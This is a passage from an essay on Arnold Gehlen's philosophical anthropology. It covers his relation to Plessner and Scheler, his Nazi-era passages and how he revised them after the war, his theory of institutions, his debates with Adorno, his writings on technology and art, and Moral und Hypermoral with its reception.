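Plessner had also answered the question in 1928, in *Die Stufen des Organischen und der Mensch* ("The Levels of the Organic and the Human"; Plessner 1981). He asked how each kind of living body relates to its surroundings. Plants have an open form of organisation, and animals have a closed one with a centre from which they sense and act. Humans have such a centre too, but their excentric positionality also lets them observe themselves, so a man can be furious and notice at the same moment how ridiculous he looks. Plessner avoided terms such as drive and spirit because he thought they had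 too many historical associations. His levels are forms of organisation, and the human level contains no extra ingredient, so Gehlen's objection to levels is much stronger against Scheler than against Plessner.

Gehlen clearly drew on Scheler. He took over the concept of world-openness and the example of the dog, and his *hiatus* plays much of the role that the power to say no plays in Scheler. His debt to Plessner is harder to establish. Gehlen's view that humans are cultural beings by nature is nearly the same as Plessner's earlier "law of natural artificiality", but both men had learned from Driesch and Uexküll, so the resemblance does not prove that Gehlen borrowed the idea.

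In the preface to the second edition (1965), Plessner objected to Scheler's view by asking why spirit should not enter a bird, if spirit is what matters and upright gait, free hands and a large brain merely help. Gehlen could have used the same argument, since he also wanted the human body to matter. Plessner disagrees with Gehlen mainly over whether action can come first. In Gehlen's account, humans have to take a position towards themselves, which seems to presuppose the distance from oneself that Plessner described. Gehlen could reply that a child acquires this distance by acting, when it feels its own arm hit the ball. But a kitten also feels its paw hit a ball and never comes to see itself from outside, so the feedback alone cannot be enough, and Plessner seems to be right on this point. His 1941 book on laughing and crying also deals with behaviour that is hard to describe as action,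 because people are overcome by it.

Even so, Gehlen's book had far more influence than Plessner's in the early Federal Republic, partly because of Plessner's exile. According to the sociologist Joachim Fischer (2016), in *Exzentrische Positionalität*, the Nazis forced Plessner out of Cologne in 1933 because his father was of Jewish origin. He went to the Netherlands and returned from Groningen only in 1952, and many of his books found attention only from the 1990s. Plessner himself added that many readers took him for a pupil working out Scheler's ideas, that Heidegger and Jaspers then attracted most of the interest, and that no discussion was possible after 1933. He thought the greatest obstacle was that his book required philosophers to care about biology. It had thus done poorly even before he left, but exile kept him from correcting this while Gehlen was gaining professorships.

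### One school?

Fischer has made the main case for treating the three founders as one school. TU Dresden's notice of the second edition of his *Philosophische Anthropologie* (2022, first published in 2008) says he treats the subject as a distinct theoretical direction, separate from the general branch of philosophy with the same name. According to a review of the study, *A Key Work on German Philosophical Anthropology*, Fischer thinks these philosophers shared an indirect approach to spirit. The German idealists had derived spirit directly from the thinking subject, but after idealism collapsed, the anthropologists approached it by comparing humans with other living things.

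The case against mostly concerns relations between the men. They seldom cited one another with approval and hardly ever worked together. Scheler and Plessner fell out, and after 1933 Plessner was in exile, driven out by the party to which Gehlen belonged. Their doctrines differ too, as Gehlen left plants out of the comparison and rejected both the concept of spirit and the division of life into levels.

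Fischer's claim seems right about the method but misleading if "school" suggests a group with teachers, pupils and shared loyalties. Nicolai Hartmann, a well-informed contemporary, saw merit in both Plessner's and Gehlen's versions of the project, which gives the claim some extra support. He defended Plessner against the charge of copying Scheler, and in his review of *Der Mensch* he called the book the new approach that people had been longing for. Fischer, in *The New Ontology and Modern Philosophical Anthropology*, also finds a close affinity between Hartmann's philosophy and that of all three founders.

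### Are humans really deficient?

An obvious objection to Gehlen is that upright gait, hands and a large brain are themselves specialisations. The human foot is about as specialised for walking as a hoof is for running. Gehlen replied that the brain is a "paradoxical organ" which, together with the hands, makes all other specialised organs superfluous. This is a fair description of what brains do, but it weakens his case, because an animal whose brain and hands make fur and claws unnecessary is not badly equipped.

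Gehlen also defended the term "deficient being" in the revised text by writing that it has only a "transitory" value and does not name what humans really are. Freyer had objected in 1949 that Gehlen pretends the human is an animal and then discovers that it would be an impossible one. Gehlen answered that this was the term's purpose.

Although this defence justifies the term, it weakens the argument. A comparison can draw attention to something odd about humans, but it cannot explain why they have culture. That explanation requires a real lack that culture made up for, and there was probably never a time when our ancestors had human bodies but no tools or learned skills. Beller, who checked the theory against recent research, concludes that it is biologically untenable and that humans are adapted to a social and cultural way of life. He adds that Gehlen later gave up two positions that biologists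 had attacked, his neglect of the emotions and his rejection of evolutionary theory, but never properly incorporated the changes into *Der Mensch*.

A more modest claim still holds, that humans depend on learned behaviour to an unusual degree and need to make much of it automatic. The story of the child and the ball depends only on this claim, not on the idea that humans are worse off than other animals.

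### What Gehlen changed after the war

*Zucht*, a central term of the 1940 edition, can mean discipline or the breeding of animals. Gehlen used both senses, listing self-discipline, education and breeding among the ways humans get into form and stay there. In the last sentence he defined the human as "the being of *Zucht*".

He also wrote about what he called highest systems of leadership, world-views from which a people learns how to understand the world, which tasks are urgent, which actions to perform or avoid, and in what ways people may act against one another. He welcomed National Socialism for separating world-view from religion, and thought it had full historical right to do so. He described those who let their thinking escape the guidance of their basic principles as intellectuals or *Aufklärer* (men of the Enlightenment), labels that could be dangerous in Germany in 1940.

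The first edition had a chapter on the heredity of character. Gehlen reasoned that because humans choose their partners consciously, the quality of the next generation depends on the ideal body they imagine. He thought a world-view could supply this ideal and that strict discipline was necessary to preserve it. He wrote here of refining a "bloodline", and elsewhere of the high performance of a particular race. Near the end he used Rosenberg's phrase about making "Germanic character values" prevail. He had been reviewing books for Rosenberg's office.

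The fourth edition of *Der Mensch* (1950) was the last that Gehlen thoroughly reworked, and the collected edition prints its text. Klinger reports that Gehlen retouched the sections on heredity and on the systems of leadership. By 1955 the table of contents listed neither, and the book ended with a chapter on "some problems of spirit". Gehlen replaced the systems of leadership with a first sketch of his theory of institutions. Rehberg explains in his foreword to the 2016 reissue of *Urmensch und Spätkultur* that Gehlen developed the theory in that later book. He kept *Zucht*, whose "law" still appears in a 1955 chapter title, and Nielsen quotes the old definition, including breeding, from the collected edition. TU Dresden's edition also makes the whole 1940 text available.

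This disproves Forsthoff's 1974 claim that Gehlen had paid no lip service to race theory. Forsthoff may have been thinking of the introduction, where Gehlen wrote that a general theory of the human comes logically before race theory and would not deal with its problems. But Gehlen treated race theory there as a legitimate science that would build on his own, and several hundred pages later he took up its themes himself. Rehberg's milder explanation is that Gehlen was being opportunistic, but opportunistic phrases of this kind are still lip service. A reviewer in 1942 recognized the book's politics and called it a monument of the new Germany.

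Gehlen could cut the passages on race without changing anything else, because his core argument does not depend on them. He argues from missing organs to action and relief without mentioning race, and a strong theory of inherited character would fit badly with his claim that humans are so unfixed.

The systems of leadership are different, because Gehlen's argument requires something outside the individual to give impulses a lasting order. In 1940 this was a world-view handed down from above, and from 1950 it was institutions. Klinger thinks the politics goes deeper, since Gehlen described even the body in terms of leading and being led, as when the eye leads the hand. This seems overstated, since eyes do guide hands and "leading one's life" is an ordinary expression in German. Klinger's suspicion is more convincing where Gehlen moved from habits of movement to morality, as though people could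 leave their principles to routine as safely as their way of walking.

According to Schloßberger, in *Habermas's New Turn towards Plessner's Philosophical Anthropology*, Gehlen was Jürgen Habermas's main opponent in philosophical anthropology from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, although both wanted an anthropology that drew on the empirical sciences. Habermas rejected Gehlen's inference that people need strict institutions because their nature is so malleable. Gehlen kept this inference when he removed the Nazi passages. It gives people no way to tell an order they should accept from one they should resist, though it does not lead to National Socialism in particular.

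## What did Gehlen argue in his postwar books?

After Gehlen dropped the "systems of leadership" of 1940, he had to explain how a lasting order can arise without a party or a prophet to establish it. In *Urmensch und Spätkultur* (Primitive Man and Late Culture, 1956), he answered by tracing institutions back to repeated practice. His other postwar books, on technology, painting and morality, mostly describe what happens to people when such institutions weaken.

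### How a habit becomes an institution

Petersen and Manstetten (2009) point out in *Beständigkeit im Raum des Sozialen* that Gehlen never exactly defined an institution. His account of institutions starts from a person with a tool rather than from an agreement between people. A stone blade cuts only if its user holds it in a certain way, so he adapts his movements to it. The cutting becomes a habit, and in time he may cut simply because there is cutting to do. Gehlen's example was a farmer who looks at his fields and says that the work must be done. Farming feeds people, but the farmer is not thinking of that. Gehlen called this the separation of motive and purpose.

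Once the two have separated, a practice can continue while its purpose changes. People set up a firm to make money, and years later the state may pay to keep it open because it provides jobs. Practices also create motives. Gehlen denied that humans have a natural drive to acquire things. Managers pursue profit because competitors would otherwise ruin the firm, and anyone who takes the job has to adopt that attitude.

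Gehlen thought that a routine becomes an institution only when people also value it for its own sake, and that this requires some ceremony. Petersen and Manstetten illustrate the point by comparing a man who eats a sandwich at midday with a family that sits down at a laid table. Gehlen himself claimed that judges and doctors owe much of their authority to their official dress.

He considered ritual the original case. When a group of hunters acts out a large and dangerous animal, they make the animal present as something that will outlast them. They change nothing about it, whereas in most other actions people try to change something.

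Gehlen used this idea to explain why people began to keep animals. No hunter could have planned it, since wild animals become tame and useful only after many generations. He therefore supposed that people first spared and tended certain animals because they were sacred. Meat and milk were unforeseen benefits that came later and gave people a new reason to keep the animals. This history is doubtful, because archaeologists now trace the domestication of sheep and goats mainly to hunters who managed wild herds to secure their supply, which they could have done without holding the animals sacred. But those hunters did not foresee dairy farming either, so Gehlen was right that a practice can acquire a use that nobody intended.

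An established institution also changes what people feel they need. Someone with a home does not look for shelter every evening, and someone with a full larder no longer worries about going hungry tomorrow. Gehlen called this "background fulfilment". He said much the same about marriage. In his view, passion seldom lasts, but in a marriage it becomes less urgent and leaves room for quieter kinds of attachment.

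Economists often treat institutions as rules that people keep or change according to the costs. Petersen and Manstetten think Gehlen better explains why even bad institutions are so hard to abolish. In his account, people have built their motives and sense of duty around them. They also think he was one-sided, since he saw the individual's inner life only as a source of trouble and denied that anyone can criticise institutions rationally.

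### Does this justify any order that lasts?

According to Beller, the philosopher Dietrich Böhler objected that security and firmness become an "empty principle of legitimation" in Gehlen's theory, so the theory would justify any stable order. Adorno, who had opposed Gehlen's appointment at Heidelberg in 1958, put a similar objection to him in public. Rehberg counts four broadcast conversations between the two from 1964 to 1967. Marino (2021), in *Critical theory vs philosophical anthropology on radio and TV*, adds a 1959 panel on modern art.

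Gehlen and Adorno debated freedom and institutions on television on 3 June 1967. By Rehberg's account, Adorno stressed that institutions oppress people and reach into their minds. He argued that people outgrow their need for institutions as they come of age, and that criticism is necessary for people's own sake. Gehlen answered that many people could not cope with their lives without an institutional framework, and spoke of the "almost humanitarian side" of institutions. He added that freedom is largely alienation, which Adorno granted. Gehlen meant that people become free by giving themselves over to something outside them. He did not mention his view that people lose all orientation unless the core of an institution is immune to objections.

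Geyer (2025), in *Institutions are more than shells*, thinks that viewers exaggerate the quarrel between Gehlen and Adorno. His reasons are that both men regarded institutions as a condition of freedom and kept conceding points to each other. He is right about the tone, but the two had disagreed sharply two years earlier in a radio debate, which is transcribed in English in *Institution*, a collection of critical histories of law. Gehlen asked whether everyone should have to bear the burden of fundamental questions, and Adorno answered "yes". Adorno argued that as long as others relieve people of responsibility, their happiness is an illusion that will one day burst. He said that people flee for protection to the very power that harms them, and he suspected Gehlen of doing the same out of despair. Gehlen replied that Adorno was making people dissatisfied with the little they had left.

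In the same conversation Gehlen called his standpoint "therapeutic". He and Adorno had lived through four forms of government and two world wars, which had destroyed many institutions and left people insecure, so he wanted to conserve those that remained. He did not rule out reform, but thought people should first serve in an institution for a long time. Someone who wanted to change the universities, for example, would need a few decades inside them to know what was wrong with them.

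This advice is reasonable for universities but poor for a criminal state, where people who serve for decades before objecting will already have done most of the harm. Gehlen had first-hand experience of such a state, having vetted appointments for the Nazi party. His reply therefore answers the charge that he opposed all change, but not Böhler's objection.

Wolfgang Harich, an East German admirer of Gehlen, raised a simpler objection. In a July 1965 letter that Wagner quotes, he sided with Gehlen against Adorno and agreed that human behaviour needs stable institutions to keep it orderly. But he added that a particular institution can itself cause chaos, and gave the private property of the industrialists Krupp and Flick as an example. An institution can last while making the lives of the people under it less secure, and Gehlen had no way to take this into account.

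### Tools, machines and automatic devices

*Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (The Soul in the Technical Age) first appeared in 1949 under another title. Gehlen expanded it in 1957, and it became his best-selling book, with 106,000 copies sold by his death. In English it is called *Man in the Age of Technology*.

Gehlen explained technology as a way to make up for the organs humans lack. Some devices replace a missing organ, as clothing replaces fur. Others strengthen an organ, as a hammer strengthens the fist, or relieve it, as a cart spares the back. An aeroplane does all three, since it stands in for the wings we lack, flies better than any bird and saves us the effort of the journey.

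Gehlen took his account of how technology develops from Hermann Schmidt, a German pioneer of control engineering. A person using a hand tool supplies both the strength and the guidance. A powered machine such as a steam engine takes over the strength, but someone still has to watch and steer it. An automatic device also takes over the guidance, as when a thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. Schmidt thought that this last step completed technology in principle, because the user no longer had anything to contribute to the process.

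Gehlen was interested in such control loops because he thought human action has the same form. Someone trying a key in a stiff lock feels the resistance and adjusts the key, so each result guides the next movement. The body also uses such loops to regulate its temperature and blood pressure without our noticing.

He used this likeness to explain why processes that run by themselves fascinate people. The heart beats by itself, walking is rhythmical, and much of what we do is habit. Gehlen believed that people respond to anything outside them that runs with the same regularity, such as the stars or a clock, because they recognise something of themselves in it. He called this resonance. He saw the same fascination in magic, where people used rites to try to keep the seasons and the rain regular. On this view, usefulness was never the only reason people built machines.

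The idea of resonance seems hard to test. It also cannot explain why industry arose when it did, since people had watched the stars for thousands of years without building steam engines. Gehlen's separate and better explanation for the timing was that science, technology and capitalist production came to depend on one another in modern times. Researchers need expensive apparatus, engineers need research, and firms need new products to survive. He regarded industrialisation as a threshold in human history comparable only to the beginning of settled farming.

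Gehlen further concluded in *Is sociology a science of man?*, his 1965 radio conversation with Adorno, that progress now "accomplishes itself by itself". He meant that more and more goods and intellectual stimulation reach more and more people, whatever anyone intends. Adorno replied that people swept along blindly have gained power over nature but not over their own affairs, and he doubted whether this should be called progress.

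### Modern painting and the end of history

In *Zeit-Bilder* (Pictures of the Time, 1960) Gehlen related styles of painting to types of society. According to Rehberg, he divided European art into three periods. Painters in feudal Europe drew on stories from religion, myth and history that viewers knew. The rising middle class preferred recognisable people and things. Abstract painting belongs to industrial society, which no longer has shared stories or a single public.

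This is why he thought modern painting needs commentary. A viewer who knows the Bible can understand a painted Annunciation, because the text came before the picture. With an abstract painting the text comes afterwards, in manifestos, catalogues and reviews, and without it most viewers do not know what the painter was trying to do. Some critics accused Gehlen of making modern art look incomprehensible, much as the Nazis had done with what they called "degenerate" art. The accusation was unfair, since he admired Picasso, Juan Gris and Mondrian for the thought in their work. According to Marino, Adorno wrote to Gehlen in December 1960 that he had found agreement "of the most unexpected kind" in the book.

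The first two editions ended warmly. Gehlen wrote that people can hold their own in front of such pictures and therefore love them. In his 1972 revision, he replaced this ending with a sarcastic list of what West Germans already had, including comfort, holidays and 20 kilograms of sweets and snacks a year, and concluded that anyone who wanted culture as well was insatiable.

He had already given a theoretical reason for this disappointment in 1961. He borrowed the word "crystallisation" from the economist Vilfredo Pareto and the American writer Roderick Seidenberg, and used it for the state of a cultural field once people have developed all its basic possibilities. He thought painters could still vary and combine what existed, but would not make another discovery as fundamental as Cubism. He believed the same had happened in religion, politics and philosophy. In his view, many people still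 longed for a single doctrine that would explain the world and how to live, but nobody could produce a convincing one any more. He expected measurable progress only in science and technology. He called this condition *post-histoire*, the time after history, in which events go on but bring no new principles.

This seems to contradict his complaint that institutions were falling apart, but both claims can be true if the industrial system, which nobody can leave, is rigid while everything that used to give people moral guidance is crumbling. Adorno agreed that the system was rigid but doubted that moral guidance was crumbling. He told Gehlen in 1965 that people follow their prescribed paths far too exactly and offer too little resistance.

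A more basic weakness of the crystallisation thesis is that knowing a field has no fundamental possibilities left would require knowing all of them, including those nobody has thought of yet. Gehlen could point to a lack of new world-views in his own time, but people living through a pause cannot tell it from an end. Within a decade the women's and environmental movements had changed politics in ways he had not expected. He could have answered that they recombined older ideas, but with a notion of novelty that flexible, hardly anything could prove him wrong.

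### *Moral und Hypermoral*

Gehlen published his last major book, *Moral und Hypermoral*, in 1969, at the height of the student protests. In it he argued that morality has more than one source, and Beller lists four. One is reciprocity, the rule that people return gifts and keep promises. Another is what Gehlen called "physiological virtue", nearly instinctive responses such as concern for a helpless child. The third is the morality of the family or clan, whose members stand by one another without weighing the sacrifice. The fourth is the ethos of institutions, which requires duty and service, above all to the state.

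The roots can conflict, and then a person does wrong whatever he decides. A minister who sends soldiers to defend the country acts rightly by the ethics of the state, whose main task, for Gehlen, is to keep a people safe. But he does wrong by the ethics of the family, because every soldier is somebody's son. Gehlen thought humanitarianism was family morality extended to all of mankind. He had no objection to kindness within a family, but he believed that people who apply family standards to politics destroy the state's ability to protect them and come to expect it to provide for everyone's comfort. He complained that the Leviathan, Hobbes's image of the powerful state, was turning into a milk cow. He called this overgrowth of one root at the expense of the others "hypermorality."

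According to Rehberg, Gehlen supported the theory by comparing Germany's surrender in 1945 to the defeat of Athens in 404 BC. Greek philosophers preached the brotherhood of man once their cities had lost power, and he believed that West German intellectuals were doing the same under American protection. He accused them of judging everything while bearing no responsibility for the results. Near the end of the book, he called anyone devilish who sets up a realm of lies and forces others to live in it. He was attacking the moralists of 1969, but this is a far better description of the Nazi regime he had served.

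Gehlen held the Frankfurt School largely responsible for the student movement. When Adorno invited him to another debate in January 1969, Gehlen threw the letter on Rehberg's desk in Aachen and said he would no longer answer. He may have answered after all, because the correspondence Marino consulted continues until 9 March, although Adorno's last letter in it dates from January. Gehlen does not seem to have noticed that the students had also turned on Adorno, who called the police when they occupied his institute on 31 January.

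Jürgen Habermas reviewed the book in 1970. As a student he had admired *Der Mensch*, and he later ranked it second only to Heidegger's *Being and Time* among the contemporary books he read in those years. In the review he rejected the idea that institutions have an ethics of their own. He argued that morality rests on the reciprocity involved in speech, since people who talk to one another have to see things from the other's side. In his view, family and state moralities are limited forms of this morality, which people have gradually extended to larger groups. If that is correct, humanitarianism is a more complete morality, and Gehlen was wrong to see it as an overgrown one. Gehlen had himself written in 1956 that nobody can communicate without taking the role of the other, which made the objection easier to make.

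Habermas titled the review "Imitated Substantiality". He thought Gehlen wanted to use argument to restore an authority that institutions can have only while nobody asks for arguments. This seems to me the more damaging criticism, since a reader who has been persuaded that institutions should be beyond question has already questioned them.

Gehlen took the review badly and told Rehberg that nobody could understand Habermas at all.

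Some of the book's claims withstand these criticisms. People feel obligations that are hard to derive from reciprocity. Gehlen mentioned a father who causes his child's death through no fault of his own. No court will convict him, but he feels guilty because a father answers for his child's life. Habermas could reply that a feeling of guilt does not prove a duty, and Petersen and Manstetten agree that Gehlen shows how institutions produce moral feelings but gives no reasons to obey them. Even so, moral demands can conflict, as when someone has to choose between loyalty to a relative and the duties of an office.

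Beller defends Gehlen against a different charge, that he valued culture only as a means of survival. He points to the importance Gehlen gave to play, ritual and asceticism, which serve no practical purpose but give people an identity. On this reading, Gehlen thought a good life consists in devotion to an idea larger than oneself. This makes him a more interesting moral thinker, though his own choice to join the Nazi Party in 1933 was a very bad one.

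Gehlen's claim that morality has several roots also does not support the priority he gave to the state. If the roots are independent, the state's demands can crowd out the others just as humanitarian demands can. Germans had seen the state's demands do this within living memory, but Gehlen warned almost entirely against humanitarian ones. He was also inconsistent about the family. Petersen and Manstetten note that he treated it as an institution in 1956 but contrasted it with institutions in 1969.

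### Who used his work?

Gehlen's theory of institutions had its greatest influence on sociologists who did not share his politics. In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, like Gehlen, began with habits, which free people from the burden of deciding. But they thought an institution arises only when people come to expect certain habits of one another. This repaired a weakness in Gehlen's account, which starts with one person and a tool and introduces other people late. It also made institutions seem less inescapable, since people who maintain an order through their expectations can change it.

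Niklas Luhmann similarly defined institutions as generalised expectations about behaviour. His idea that social systems reduce the complexity of the world is close to Gehlen's idea of relief, but Luhmann dropped the anthropology and wrote about systems instead of human needs.

The philosopher Hans Blumenberg agreed with Gehlen that humans are poorly equipped and have to keep an overwhelming reality at a distance, but he thought they do so with myths, metaphors and rhetoric as well as institutions. In his view, people who have to act without certainty can persuade one another and reach a provisional agreement, so they do not need an order closed to objections.

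Interest in the theory declined with the rise of the student movement. Petersen and Manstetten tried to revive it for environmental policy. They suggest, for example, that a taste for large cars comes more from institutions than from greed, so appeals to better values will not change it.

On the right, Gehlen's reputation rests more on his attack on humanitarianism. Armin Mohler, a forerunner of today's New Right, admired him as the conservatives' master thinker, and "hypermorality" later became a favourite word of those who opposed admitting refugees. They could find support in *Moral und Hypermoral*, but Gehlen fits less well into a movement that appeals to family and tradition. He traced humanitarianism to the family, admired abstract painting and thought that nobody could return to pre-industrial life.

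In his 2025 history, Wagner argues that West Germans learned to think about their society in sociological terms from former supporters of the Nazi regime, such as Gehlen, as well as from liberal democrats. He says accounts centred on the Frankfurt School leave out the former supporters' role. The broadcasts are good evidence for his view, since Gehlen reached a wide audience through them and appeared on equal terms with Adorno.

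Christoph Menke, a third-generation member of the Frankfurt School, discussed the 1967 debate in his farewell lecture, "Apology of the Institution", in February 2025. Geyer reports that Menke opposed both Gehlen's praise of subordination and the idea that institutions merely suppress freedom. Menke defended institutions for the sake of politics and change, whereas Gehlen had defended them for the sake of stability.
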